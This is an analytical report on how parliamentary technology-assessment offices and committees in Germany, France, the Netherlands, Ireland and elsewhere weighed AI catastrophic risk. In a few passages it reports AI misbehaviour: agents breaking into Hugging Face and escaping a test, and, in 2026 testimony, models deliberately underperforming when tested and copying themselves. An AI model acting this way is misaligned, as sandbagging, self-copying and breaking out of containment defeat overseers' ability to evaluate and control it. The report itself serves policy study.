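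An outside research institution, the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, runs the German parliament's technology assessment office, TAB, according to Helmholtz's *Generative AI*, an interview with one of the office's authors. In 2023 TAB published five reports totaling 1,000 pages and presented its results to committees six times. Most members of the Bundestag probably know its work from the short summaries, if at all.

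The Dutch Rathenau Instituut writes for politicians and takes part in public debate. In its annual report, the Rathenau Instituut (2024) noted that evaluators had urged it to be less modest and to take positions more often. In 2023 it introduced the scan, a short overview of the main social issues around a new technology. It said that Dutch members of parliament, among others, had received the first scans enthusiastically.

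### A German study in ten weeks

The Bundestag's education and research committee requested a study of ChatGPT on 10 February 2023, just over two months after the chatbot's release, according to TAB's *Study launched on the impact of ChatGPT and comparable systems* (2023). The committee received the study ten weeks later. *ChatGPT und andere Computermodelle zur Sprachverarbeitung* ("ChatGPT and other computer models for language processing"; Albrecht, 2023) covers how such models work and their possible uses and effects. It came out of a TAB project on AI in education, and Helmholtz's account of it focuses on schools and research, where chatbots make cheating easier but also give more people access to knowledge.

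The committee discussed the study in public with invited experts on 26 April, five days after the study's date, as announced in TAB's *Study on ChatGPT for the German Bundestag* (2023). It helps to have the study first, because members who have all read the same introduction can spend their time on what the experts dispute, whereas several of the Canadian witnesses had to use part of their five minutes to explain the basics.

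Two of the experts who sent papers, Rasmus Rothe and Tina Klüwer, represented the KI Bundesverband, an association of German AI companies. In *Expertengespräch ChatGPT*, Rothe called the chatbot's popularity a turning point and expected "exponential" improvements to follow. He wanted to discuss its uses and Germany's position. Witnesses who feared a catastrophe also expected rapid progress.

Albrecht's study is dated only 30 days after the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter, so he had little time to assess the debate the letter started. The committee had also asked him about a product that people were already using.

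### The European network and the workshop in Brussels

The European offices belong to a network called EPTA, which published the joint report *Generative Artificial Intelligence* in October 2023. Fifteen members contributed, and editors from Denmark, Germany, Norway and Catalonia combined their texts. They wrote that AI could reshape whole societies and that parliaments had to take an active part in protecting the public interest.

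Albrecht was one of the editors. The Karlsruhe institute that runs TAB also helped Austrian researchers write ÖAW-ITA's *Generative Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), a brief for the Austrian parliament. The German, Austrian and European documents are therefore not three independent opinions where they agree. The offices share their few specialists, which saves money but makes one group's oversights more likely to reach several parliaments.

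The Austrian brief also conveys a judgement through its wording. It describes generative AI as reviving "old" dreams, hopes and fears about what AI can do, as well as "very concrete" fears for democratic societies. Readers will naturally take the concrete fears more seriously. But a fear's age does not determine whether it is justified, and people also worried about propaganda long before ChatGPT.

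EPTA presented its report at a conference in the Catalan parliament on 9 October 2023. Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor and a well-known critic of AI research, gave the opening speech to an audience that included the chair of the Bundestag committee, according to TAB's *International Conference on opportunities and risks of generative artificial intelligence* (2023). Marcus has long argued that deep learning will reach its limits, but he had signed the pause letter. Someone can doubt that AGI is close and still want stricter control of existing systems, and the French office later had trouble fitting this combination of views into its scheme.

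The European Parliament's panel, STOA, held a workshop on 7 November 2023 with AI experts, policymakers and civil society groups, according to García Higuera (2023), in *Generative AI*. The Bletchley summit had ended five days earlier, and three days after the workshop France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for foundation models. A workshop takes less time than a study, so it can reach members at such a moment. However, members must judge between the speakers themselves, and anyone who did not attend depends on the summary.

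### The Dutch scan

The Rathenau Instituut published its scan of generative AI on 6 December 2023, two days before negotiators agreed on the AI Act. It introduced the scan by reporting that some experts think computers are becoming powerful enough to threaten humanity's survival, while others think this is exaggerated or point to short-term risks such as prejudice and incorrect output (Rathenau Instituut's *Generative AI*). The institute did not say how many experts held each view or which view had better evidence.

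Rathenau Instituut's scan *Generatieve AI* (2023) dealt mainly with concerns closer to daily life than catastrophic risk. It asked what it means to be human in a world of robots, who profits from the systems and who bears the costs, and it considered creative workers, the quality of jobs and the environment. Throughout, it raised concerns about democracy, because generative AI can disrupt public debate and because a few technology companies were gaining so much power that governments might lose their ability to steer digital technology. This is also a concern about losing control, but to companies rather than to the AI systems themselves.

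The Rathenau Instituut concluded that generative AI worsened the known risks of digitalisation and added new ones, for example to intellectual property and human development. It wanted governments to review and tighten their policies, and warned that even with the AI Act these policies might not be enough (*Risks of generative AI necessitate restraint in use*). It also asked organisations, companies and citizens to consider whether they could use the technology responsibly at all.

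The institute called for caution without deciding whether AI might kill everyone, so politicians on either side of that question could accept its advice. But restraint by users does little to reduce the dangers that safety witnesses described, because a hospital that declines to use a chatbot, for example, has no influence on how a company trains the next one.

### What OPECST concluded about AGI

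The French office had much more time. The governing bodies of both chambers asked it in July 2023 to study new developments in AI, and it adopted its report on 28 November 2024. It had appointed four rapporteurs from four political camps, but one, Huguette Tiegna, lost her seat after the president dissolved the National Assembly in June 2024. The other three held many hearings and visited places including San Francisco, New York and the Netherlands.

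*ChatGPT, et après ?* ("ChatGPT, and what next?"; Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin, 2024) devotes about eleven pages to AGI and existential risk, under a heading that mentions *The Terminator*. The Australian Senate committee, which reported two days earlier, devoted four paragraphs to catastrophic risk. The French rapporteurs defined AGI as a system that can perform any human cognitive task. Such a system might go on to surpass people in everything, which they called the "singularity".

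They collected evidence on both sides. Claude 3, a model from Anthropic, remarked during a test that somebody seemed to be testing it. GPT-4 solved a physics problem from the entrance examination for the École Polytechnique, and a Google DeepMind model helped solve an open problem in mathematics. Siméon Campos of SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk, showed them a projection of the computing power of future models up to 2032. On the other hand, the computer scientist Gérard Berry compared forecasts of AGI to forecasts of perfect electricity storage, a hope that has been repeatedly disappointed. Less than three weeks before the report was adopted, the news site The Information wrote that OpenAI's next model was improving less than earlier ones had, and Sam Altman, the company's head, replied that there was "no wall".

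The rapporteurs concluded that AGI was possible but not at all certain, that the singularity was less likely than AGI, and that existential risk was less likely still. The reasoning behind this ranking is sound if each event can happen only after the one before it:

P(catastrophe) = P(AGI) × P(singularity, given AGI) × P(catastrophe, given the singularity)

The rapporteurs gave no figures, but if the three probabilities on the right were, for illustration, 50%, 40% and 25%, the chance of AGI would be 50%, the chance of the singularity 20% and the chance of catastrophe 5%. These chances fall at each step, as the rapporteurs said they would, but few people would call a 5% chance of human extinction negligible. The probabilities fall along any chain of uncertain events, so the ranking does not show that the last one is small.

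The chain also leaves out catastrophes that don't require a singularity, such as one that a terrorist could cause with a model that is good at virology and mediocre at everything else. The rapporteurs did treat large-scale cyberattacks as a present danger, in a separate chapter, and referred developers to the national cybersecurity agency's advice, which includes doing a risk analysis before training a model.

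They were also inconsistent about timing. They wrote that "no rational analysis" justified predicting AGI in the short or medium term, but a page later they wrote that AGI would become fairly probable if more data and computing power kept making models better. They added that this condition was only a conjecture. That is a good reason to be unsure about the date, but it does not justify calling everyone who expects AGI soon irrational.

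### Three camps

OPECST then sorted the experts into techno-pessimists, moderate pessimists and techno-optimists. Sabatou and colleagues spent about five pages on the first camp, mostly on its supposed links with transhumanism, the movement to improve human nature through technology. They argued that Elon Musk and others frighten people about AI to sell them a remedy, such as the brain implants made by Musk's company Neuralink. They took part of this theory from Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer science professor who testified to them. They also included a box on transhumanism that goes back as far as Dante. They did not explain in these pages why an AI system might come to resist its operators.

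Musk's motives deserve suspicion because he signed the pause letter and soon invested heavily in his own AI company, xAI. But a warning can be correct even if the person giving it profits from it, and many of the letter's signatories had no commercial interest in it. The rapporteurs did not question LeCun's motives in the same way, although he worked for Meta when they met him and Meta also had a commercial interest in what lawmakers believed about the danger.

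Only two of the people the rapporteurs heard belonged to the first camp, and they had different worries. Campos was optimistic about AI's short-term benefits but said it would probably cause his death. In the passage on his camp, the rapporteurs reported this fear without his reasons for it, which made it easy to dismiss. Laurent Alexandre, an entrepreneur and essayist, expected a growing share of people to become economically useless, leading to violence and a crisis of civilisation. He saw four possible responses to AGI: people could resign themselves to it, ban it, shut it out of the physical world or enhance their own brains. He thought the last was the most likely. Alexandre's testimony fits the theory about transhumanism well, but the rapporteurs recorded nothing similar from Campos.

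Sabatou and colleagues put Yoshua Bengio in the middle camp. He told them he was "agnostic" about AGI and recommended preventive measures, many of them from the interim version of the international scientific review that he chaired. They considered his position better founded than that of the techno-pessimists, but objected that it still assumed an existential risk. That objection is not quite fair, because people can prepare for a danger without assuming it is real, as they do when they insure a house. The rapporteurs had also named Bengio among the signatories of the pause letter, which they treated as a techno-pessimist project, so their camps overlapped more than they admitted.

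### LeCun's evidence

Yann LeCun was the most prominent member of the third camp. When the rapporteurs met him at New York University, he told them that AI was still very far from having common sense or understanding time and the physical world, and that it could not master complex planning or act autonomously with goals of its own. He considered all these abilities necessary for what the rapporteurs called "strong AI". LeCun saw nothing to rule out AGI in the distant future, but he did not think that the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, brought it much closer. Alexandre Sabatou, one of the rapporteurs, later recalled LeCun's image of researchers who keep digging and eventually hit a layer of granite.

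LeCun's argument is specific enough for others to test, unlike many forecasts in this debate. It is stronger against AGI than against loss of control, because a system can cause serious trouble without having every human ability. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026 without needing to understand how a stone falls, though they did need to plan and to act without supervision, two of the abilities that LeCun had said were far off.

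The rapporteurs clearly preferred his camp. They wrote that its attention to tangible difficulties suited practical regulation and restored the full meaning of realistic political action. They attributed most techno-pessimism to a failure to demystify AI and to transhumanist beliefs without a scientific basis. OPECST's own summary, *ChatGPT, et après ?* (2024), opens by describing a spectre that feeds "irrational" anxieties and excessive expectations.

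### From the verdict to the recommendations

When the office met to adopt the report, Corinne Narassiguin, another of the rapporteurs, called AGI an uncertain and distant hypothesis. When Piednoir asked whether a moratorium was a good idea, Narassiguin replied that it was totally illusory, because any company in the world could invest in AI, and accused Musk of duplicity. Joël Bruneau, a deputy, came closer to the question of control when he asked whether AI was still a tool if it could one day give itself commands. He also asked about its energy use, and Patrick Chaize, the third rapporteur, answered only that question.

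None of the 18 recommendations Sabatou presented dealt with loss of control or with testing models for dangerous capabilities. Most concerned training, research, jobs, copyright and an independent French or European AI industry. Five were about the summit France would host in February 2025. The rapporteurs wanted participants to drop the exclusive focus on risk that had prevailed since the Bletchley summit, and to place world governance of AI under the United Nations. The first request was easy to grant because the French president had already chosen themes such as work and culture for the summit.

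Unusually, the testimony on catastrophe had the opposite effect to the one the witnesses wanted. The claim that AI could cause extinction reached "recorded" on the uptake scale, but the office then recommended that governments spend less meeting time on danger.

| Office and date | How it gathered evidence | How it conveyed disagreement | Main conclusion or advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAB, April 2023 | One author's study for a committee | Invited experts discussed the study with members | Chatbots help both cheating and access to knowledge |
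| EPTA, October 2023 | Texts from 15 members of the network | Editors combined the national perspectives | Parliaments should take an active part |
| STOA, November 2023 | A workshop with experts, policymakers and civil society | Participants spoke for themselves | A published summary of the event |
| Rathenau Instituut, December 2023 | A short scan for policymakers and politicians | A list of views on extinction, without a verdict | Tighten policy and use generative AI with restraint |
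| OPECST, November 2024 | Hearings and visits by members of parliament | Three camps, followed by a verdict | AGI is uncertain and distant; summits should not be only about risk |

### Did the offices dismiss the danger too early?

OPECST's *Compte rendu n° 222* (2026) records another public hearing, held on 2 April 2026. Piednoir opened the hearing by saying that some developments were arriving faster than the office had imagined. Patrick Pérez, who runs the French AI laboratory Kyutai, said that in some fields language models had gone from primary school to university level within a year. Jean-Frédéric Gerbeau of Inria, the national computer science institute, said that in mathematics the models had gone from student to researcher level, and that some of his colleagues were finishing proofs in hours that would once have taken them weeks.

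Sabatou asked the researchers whether this progress would hit a ceiling. He reminded them of LeCun's remark about granite, but said Bengio had thought AGI could come very quickly. The 2024 report described Bengio only as agnostic. The two accounts are compatible if Bengio gave the rapporteurs the same range he had given Canadian members that February, from a few years to two decades. In that case, the rapporteurs passed on his uncertainty but left out the possibility that AGI could arrive within a few years, which was his reason for wanting to act.

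None of the four researchers on the panel gave a date or a probability. Daniel Andler, a philosopher on the office's scientific council, warned against assuming that someone would overcome the obstacles facing AI, since some obstacles in science have never been overcome. He also pointed out that everyone in the room was interested in AI and most favoured developing it, so they were likely to reinforce one another's belief that it would succeed.

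In the office's defence, its members could not have known any of this in 2024. They had heard serious scientists on both sides, the news from OpenAI was discouraging, and no AI agents had yet broken out of a test. An office does its job if it reports the evidence available at the time, even if that evidence later changes. This defence works well for the Rathenau Instituut, which listed the views and left the question open, and for TAB, which had ten weeks to answer a question about a chatbot.

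OPECST went beyond the evidence available in 2024 when it called the fear of AGI a belief without a scientific basis. The evidence supported the weaker claim that nobody knew when AGI would arrive. There were also signs that progress might continue by another route. In September 2024 OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, and Pérez later named such techniques as a main cause of the rapid gains. The rapporteurs could have presented Bengio's range alongside LeCun's doubts and said which future results would favour one or the other, so that members could update the report themselves.

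Arthur Grimonpont of the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) gave the 2026 hearing the kind of detail that the 2024 report lacked. He described models that notice when they are being tested and deliberately do worse, and others that copy themselves, at least in experiments. He said biosecurity experts thought AI had already multiplied the probability of a man-made pandemic by five, but he did not give the starting probability, so the size of the new one is unclear. Grimonpont wanted a binding treaty, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, to ban AI uses and capabilities that put other countries at unacceptable risk.

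Summing up the discussion, Narassiguin said that existential risks remained very present, but that people had somewhat neglected them in favour of short-term risks from everyday use. This was a marked change of tone for a rapporteur who had called AGI distant sixteen months earlier. But she immediately asked how France could depend less on American technology, and the speakers who replied discussed that. Piednoir ended by saying that nobody could stop AI and that it would be unrealistic to go much beyond safeguards for things like personal data and copyright.

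The French government has set up a national institute to evaluate the safety of AI models, Inésia, a step that was not among the 18 recommendations. Gerbeau told the hearing that model evaluation was still a wide-open subject and that agents raised questions about loss of control. In Germany, TAB has a project on the potential and risks of AI agents, which EPTA (2023) lists among its members' newer work. AI agents are much closer to the safety witnesses' concerns than chatbots in schools were.

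## Ireland, the Netherlands and other parliaments

Several other parliaments discussed AI at length but said little about catastrophe. Their members may have heard the argument that AI could cause one and turned to other matters, or nobody may have presented it to them. There is little sign that anyone did in Ireland or New Zealand, but a student made the argument in writing to the parliament of New South Wales. The Dutch House of Representatives voted unanimously for research into AI safety.

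### Ireland before its AI committee

The Oireachtas, Ireland's parliament, first took up the subject in its enterprise committee. In June 2023, three weeks after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction risk, Gregory O'Hare, a professor of AI at Trinity College Dublin, told the committee that AI was developing faster than lawmakers could draft laws. Safety witnesses in Ottawa made a similar point, but O'Hare's examples were milder. According to LBC's *AI developing faster than laws aiming to regulate it, academic warns* (2023), the committee heard that AI could lower white-collar salaries and cause diplomatic incidents.

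The enterprise committee reported on AI in the workplace that October and met on 15 May 2024 to discuss AI's impact on businesses. The opening remarks (Oireachtas, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Businesses*, 2024) were about how Ireland could best position itself to face AI's challenges and seize its opportunities, a question that leads naturally to skills and investment.

The Dáil, the lower house, was just as optimistic in early 2025. Ireland's first minister of state with AI in the job title opened its 19 February debate, *Maximising Artificial Intelligence* (2025). On 29 April, during questions about the Paris AI summit, a deputy who had worked in the technology industry called AI "one of the biggest economic opportunities of our generation" (Oireachtas, 2025). The deputy also mentioned dangers, all of them cases of governments deliberately using AI that works as intended: social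 credit scoring in China, the Israeli army's use of AI in Palestine, and Iran's use of it against women under the hijab law.

### The joint committee on AI

The same deputy welcomed the creation of a joint committee of both houses on AI. Its chair, Malcolm Byrne, set out his aims in the Kildare Nationalist article *AI committee will 'explore how it will impact on different aspects'*, naming jobs, education, personal data and the ethical development of models. He accepted that people had "some very legitimate concerns", but he was mostly thinking about work. "Robots aren't going to take over every human function," he said, though he expected workers who use AI to replace those who don't.

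The committee first met in June 2025. It heard Alan Smeaton and Susan Leavy of the Insight Centre, an Irish research institute for data science, and Ciaran Seoighe of the funding body Research Ireland. Members asked questions for most of two and a half hours. The subjects included health, sustainability, regulation, trust, the digital divide and education, according to the Insight Centre's *Insight members address Joint Oireachtas Committee on AI* (2025).

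Patricia Scanlon, who chairs the government's AI Advisory Council, prepared a more urgent statement for the hearing on 24 June. She wanted action across government on both opportunities and risks, but she urged speed because "other countries are racing to become AI hubs". She thought Ireland could become Europe's preferred base for AI if it fundamentally changed its approach to regulation, according to The Irish Times' *Ireland must act quickly or lose chance to be leading player* (2025). Unlike Yoshua Bengio's plea for speed in Ottawa, her argument rests on competition for business rather than a forecast about superhuman AI, so it would be just as strong if AI stopped improving.

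After holding hearings in five months of 2025, the committee published a first interim report with 85 recommendations. The report called for an immediate, coordinated approach across government, led by a new national AI Office, and asked the Oireachtas to make the committee permanent, according to RTÉ, the Irish public broadcaster. RTÉ's story does not mention weapons or loss of control, though a news story can cover only a few of the recommendations.

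The gravest reported warnings, in February 2026, were about democracy. The committee heard that AI could destroy Ireland's democratic institutions, in a session with the National Union of Journalists, Media Literacy Ireland and NewsBrands Ireland, which represents 16 national news publishers (RTÉ's *AI could destroy democratic institutions in Ireland, committee hears*). The same month, Abeba Birhane, director of the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, told an Oireachtas committee that generative AI was a "major threat" to truth and public trust. She argued that such systems produce convincing content without regard for accuracy. Her example was a fake video of Catherine Connolly, then a presidential candidate, withdrawing from the election (ADAPT Centre's *Generative AI Poses "Major Threat" to Democracy*, 2026).

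The danger Birhane described is that voters stop being able to tell what is true. One could call this catastrophic if it destroyed democracy, since catastrophic risk includes the collapse of vital systems. But it could happen with the models of 2026, and does not require a model to help build a weapon or resist its operators. The evidence for the danger is also mixed, because the video shows how easily somebody can fake a candidate's withdrawal, but Connolly won the election.

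### A bill for another committee

The Irish government sent the outline of its AI bill to the enterprise committee in January 2026, rather than to the AI committee. The bill creates the AI Office, the supervising authorities and the criminal penalties through which the EU's AI Act will operate in Ireland, according to Oireachtas' *Bill Digest Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026). The AI committee still gave its opinion in its second interim report on 9 June, which made 39 recommendations. The main one was that the office should be independent of any government department (FoxxeLabs' *Irish Oireachtas Committee Demands Independent AI Office as August Deadline Looms* (2026)). The Dáil was due to debate the bill about two weeks later.

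The bill gave members little reason to ask about frontier models, because EU law already set out developers' duties for such models and the European Commission enforces them. Someone who wanted stricter rules on loss of control would have achieved more in Brussels than in Dublin.

Warnings about extinction reached Irish politics in the autumn of 2026, when Ireland held the presidency of the Council of the EU, but apparently not through testimony to the AI committee. In September the minister Peter Burke said that the risks of AI had to be assessed, after a warning that it could "kill all humans" (Burne, 2026, *Minister says AI risks will be assessed*). A month later the prime minister, Micheál Martin, planned a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair (The Irish Times, 2026, *Taoiseach to chair new Cabinet AI committee*). In November, as EU leaders debated regulation, Geoffrey Hinton warned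 that humanity could be "toast" (Burne, 2026, *‘Godfather of AI’ warns humanity could be ‘toast’*), the word he had used in the Canadian Senate.

The committee was finishing a third interim report by then. Brennan (2026) reported in *Oireachtas committee members 'sought to water down report on artificial intelligence'* that some members had tried to weaken it. The newspaper filed the story under social media and Elon Musk, which suggests that the dispute was not about extinction.

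Neither press reports nor the witnesses' own institutions mention anyone telling the Irish committee that AI might kill everyone or escape human control, or estimating when AGI might arrive. The full transcripts could contain a passing remark, but a witness who made these dangers the main point would probably have attracted a headline. It seems more likely that nobody made this case to the committee than that members heard it and rejected it.

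### The Dutch motion on safety research

The Dutch House of Representatives had a standing committee for digital affairs throughout this period. On 25 January 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT's release, the committee debated AI with two members of the government. They discussed the cabinet's response to a report by the WRR, a scientific council that advises the government. The report had described AI as a new "system technology", one that changes a whole society as electricity did (Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2023)). The cabinet had written its response in October 2022, before the release.

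Later, probably that same year, committee member Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz of the liberal party D66 went further and filed a motion for more scientific research on AI safety, which the House accepted unanimously. The source is Pakhuis de Zwijger's *AI existential risk and what to do about it*, the programme for a public debate in Amsterdam. She was due to speak there alongside Connor Leahy, who later testified in Ottawa, Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, and Joep Meindertsma, a founder of the protest movement PauseAI. The Existential Risk Observatory, which later wrote to Australia's senators, streamed the event.

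She probably had catastrophic risk in mind, at least in part, given the people she associated with. Those associations do not show that the campaigners gave her the idea, since the motion came before the debate. The unanimous vote also does not mean that every member believed in the danger. Research costs little and imposes no restrictions, so a member who considered extinction a fantasy could still vote for studies of how to make AI reliable. "AI safety" is about as flexible a term as "AI alignment" in the Japanese Diet's resolutions. A Dutch government may decline to carry out a motion, and it is unclear whether this one led to any new funding.

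Members had other opportunities to learn about the subject. The Rathenau Instituut told them in its scan of generative AI that experts disagreed about extinction. The House also arranged a round table on AI diplomacy, prompted by a letter from the foreign minister dated 14 November 2024. The list of participants, *AI-diplomatie*, includes Haroon Sheikh, who helped write the WRR's report and contributed to the international scientific review that Bengio chaired. Sheikh knew the evidence on weapons and loss of control, but he may not have discussed it with members. The other guests included the Dutch ambassador for cyber affairs, a data protection specialist and an ethics professor who was an ambassador for a network that wanted a European AI laboratory modelled on CERN.

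### What the economic affairs committee wanted to know

The Dutch case also shows that the focus of a hearing can depend heavily on which committee takes up the subject. Claire Martens-America proposed that the Tweede Kamer's economic affairs committee hold a public round table called "Making the most of AI's opportunities" (*AI-kansen optimaal benutten*). Its main question was how the Netherlands could make optimal use of the opportunities that AI seemed to offer, and the first sub-question was which existing policies helped with this.

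An expert on engineered pandemics would have struggled to answer either question. The best available answer would have been Greg Sadler's argument in Canberra that safety work wins public trust. That argument suits an economic committee, but it treats safety as a means to growth. It would give members no reason to test models if they found that people were happy to use them untested.

The digital affairs committee is responsible for the technology itself, so a member can raise safety there without first connecting it to growth. But its members must also follow many other technologies. When six of them met the state secretary for digitalisation on 30 January 2025 to discuss emerging technologies, their papers included letters on quantum cryptography, according to the committee's transcript.

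The committee is only part of the explanation. Martens-America belongs to the VVD, a centre-right, pro-business party, and she might have asked the same questions on any committee. Members choose committees that suit their interests, so it is hard to separate the effect of a committee from the views of its members. Still, once a committee has approved such questions, its staff will look for witnesses who can answer them, and those witnesses are unlikely to study loss of control.

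Individual members can avoid the problem by putting written questions to ministers. On 6 February 2026, Zwinkels, a Christian Democrat, asked about a news article that called an autonomous AI assistant a "disaster waiting to happen". Zwinkels also asked whether the government shared experts' concerns that increasingly autonomous assistants endangered security and privacy (Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Zwinkels* (2026)). This is close to Bengio's concern about autonomy, though on a much smaller scale. The government took almost twelve weeks to reply, a long time given how quickly the assistant was spreading.

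### A student's letter in New South Wales

The parliament of New South Wales, Australia's most populous state, opened an inquiry into AI in 2023. Evan Hockings, a doctoral student in quantum computing at the University of Sydney, wrote the ninth submission, which the inquiry received on 5 October. He wrote that he was "extremely concerned about the existential risk posed by AI systems". His *Submission to the NSW inquiry into AI* (Hockings, 2023) takes its definition of existential risk from the philosopher Toby Ord.

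Hockings wrote as a worried citizen with scientific training in a field other than AI. But he usefully defined his terms for members, since the federal Senate committee later used "existential risks" in a different sense. State members who read the ninth submission would have known what campaigners meant by the phrase.

A student presented the argument about catastrophic AI risk to the New South Wales parliament, but he had no organisation behind him and members could easily have ignored him. It would be wrong to say that they considered and rejected the argument unless their report or questions showed that they had.

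### New Zealand

New Zealand's politicians had access to the argument for acting on catastrophic AI risk before most others. *Catastrophic Risk from Rapid Developments in Artificial Intelligence*, published in the journal *Policy Quarterly* in 2020, urged the country to monitor, anticipate and reduce catastrophic and existential risks from new technologies. It proposed a dedicated policy team to apply international research to New Zealand's circumstances.

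New Zealand's government did not sign the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023 (Science Media Centre's *AI Safety Summit in the UK*, 2023), so a witness there could not hold it to the declaration, as Good Ancestors did with the Australian government in Canberra. Andrew Lensen, an AI lecturer at Victoria University of Wellington, was among the local experts who might have testified. He supported the summit's focus on frontier models. He also commented on an open letter in which more than twenty experts asked the government to regulate AI better, but that letter stressed low public trust and possible harms (Science Media Centre's *AI experts call for more regulation in NZ*).

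New Zealand members of parliament heard about AI at a science forum on 12 August 2025. Te Taka Keegan demonstrated a new AI that speaks Māori. Jaco Fourie, who works on machine vision at the research company Lincoln Agritech, told them that AI was a useful tool but not real intelligence, and that it was dangerous to treat it as if it were. He argued that intelligence includes the ability to choose the right tool and use it correctly, according to Royal Society Te Apārangi (2025).

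Fourie's warning is sensible for anyone tempted to let a chatbot make a medical decision. But his definition is now a less convincing reason to regard AI as a mere tool, because the AI agents of 2026 choose software tools and use them to finish long tasks. The forum had no bill to amend and no report to write, so members did not need to settle whether AI is a mere tool.

A general web search finds no testimony to a New Zealand select committee about catastrophic AI risk. The search leaves out the parliament's own records, where a letter like Hockings's would be, so it is weaker evidence than the press coverage of the Irish hearings.

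### Place on the uptake scale

| Parliament | Claim or request | Step reached | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | AI could destroy democratic institutions | Heard | Hearing in February 2026 |
| Ireland | AI could cause extinction or escape human control | None found | Press reports and witnesses' accounts of the hearings |
| Netherlands | The government should support more research on AI safety | Recommended | Unanimous motion in the House |
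| New South Wales | AI poses an existential risk | Heard | Hockings's submission |
| New Zealand | AI could cause a catastrophe | None found | General web search only |

The Dutch entry is based on a single sentence in an event programme, and including it is as generous as including Japan's alignment research. If the motion concerns only the reliability of everyday systems, it would not count as a measure against catastrophic risk.
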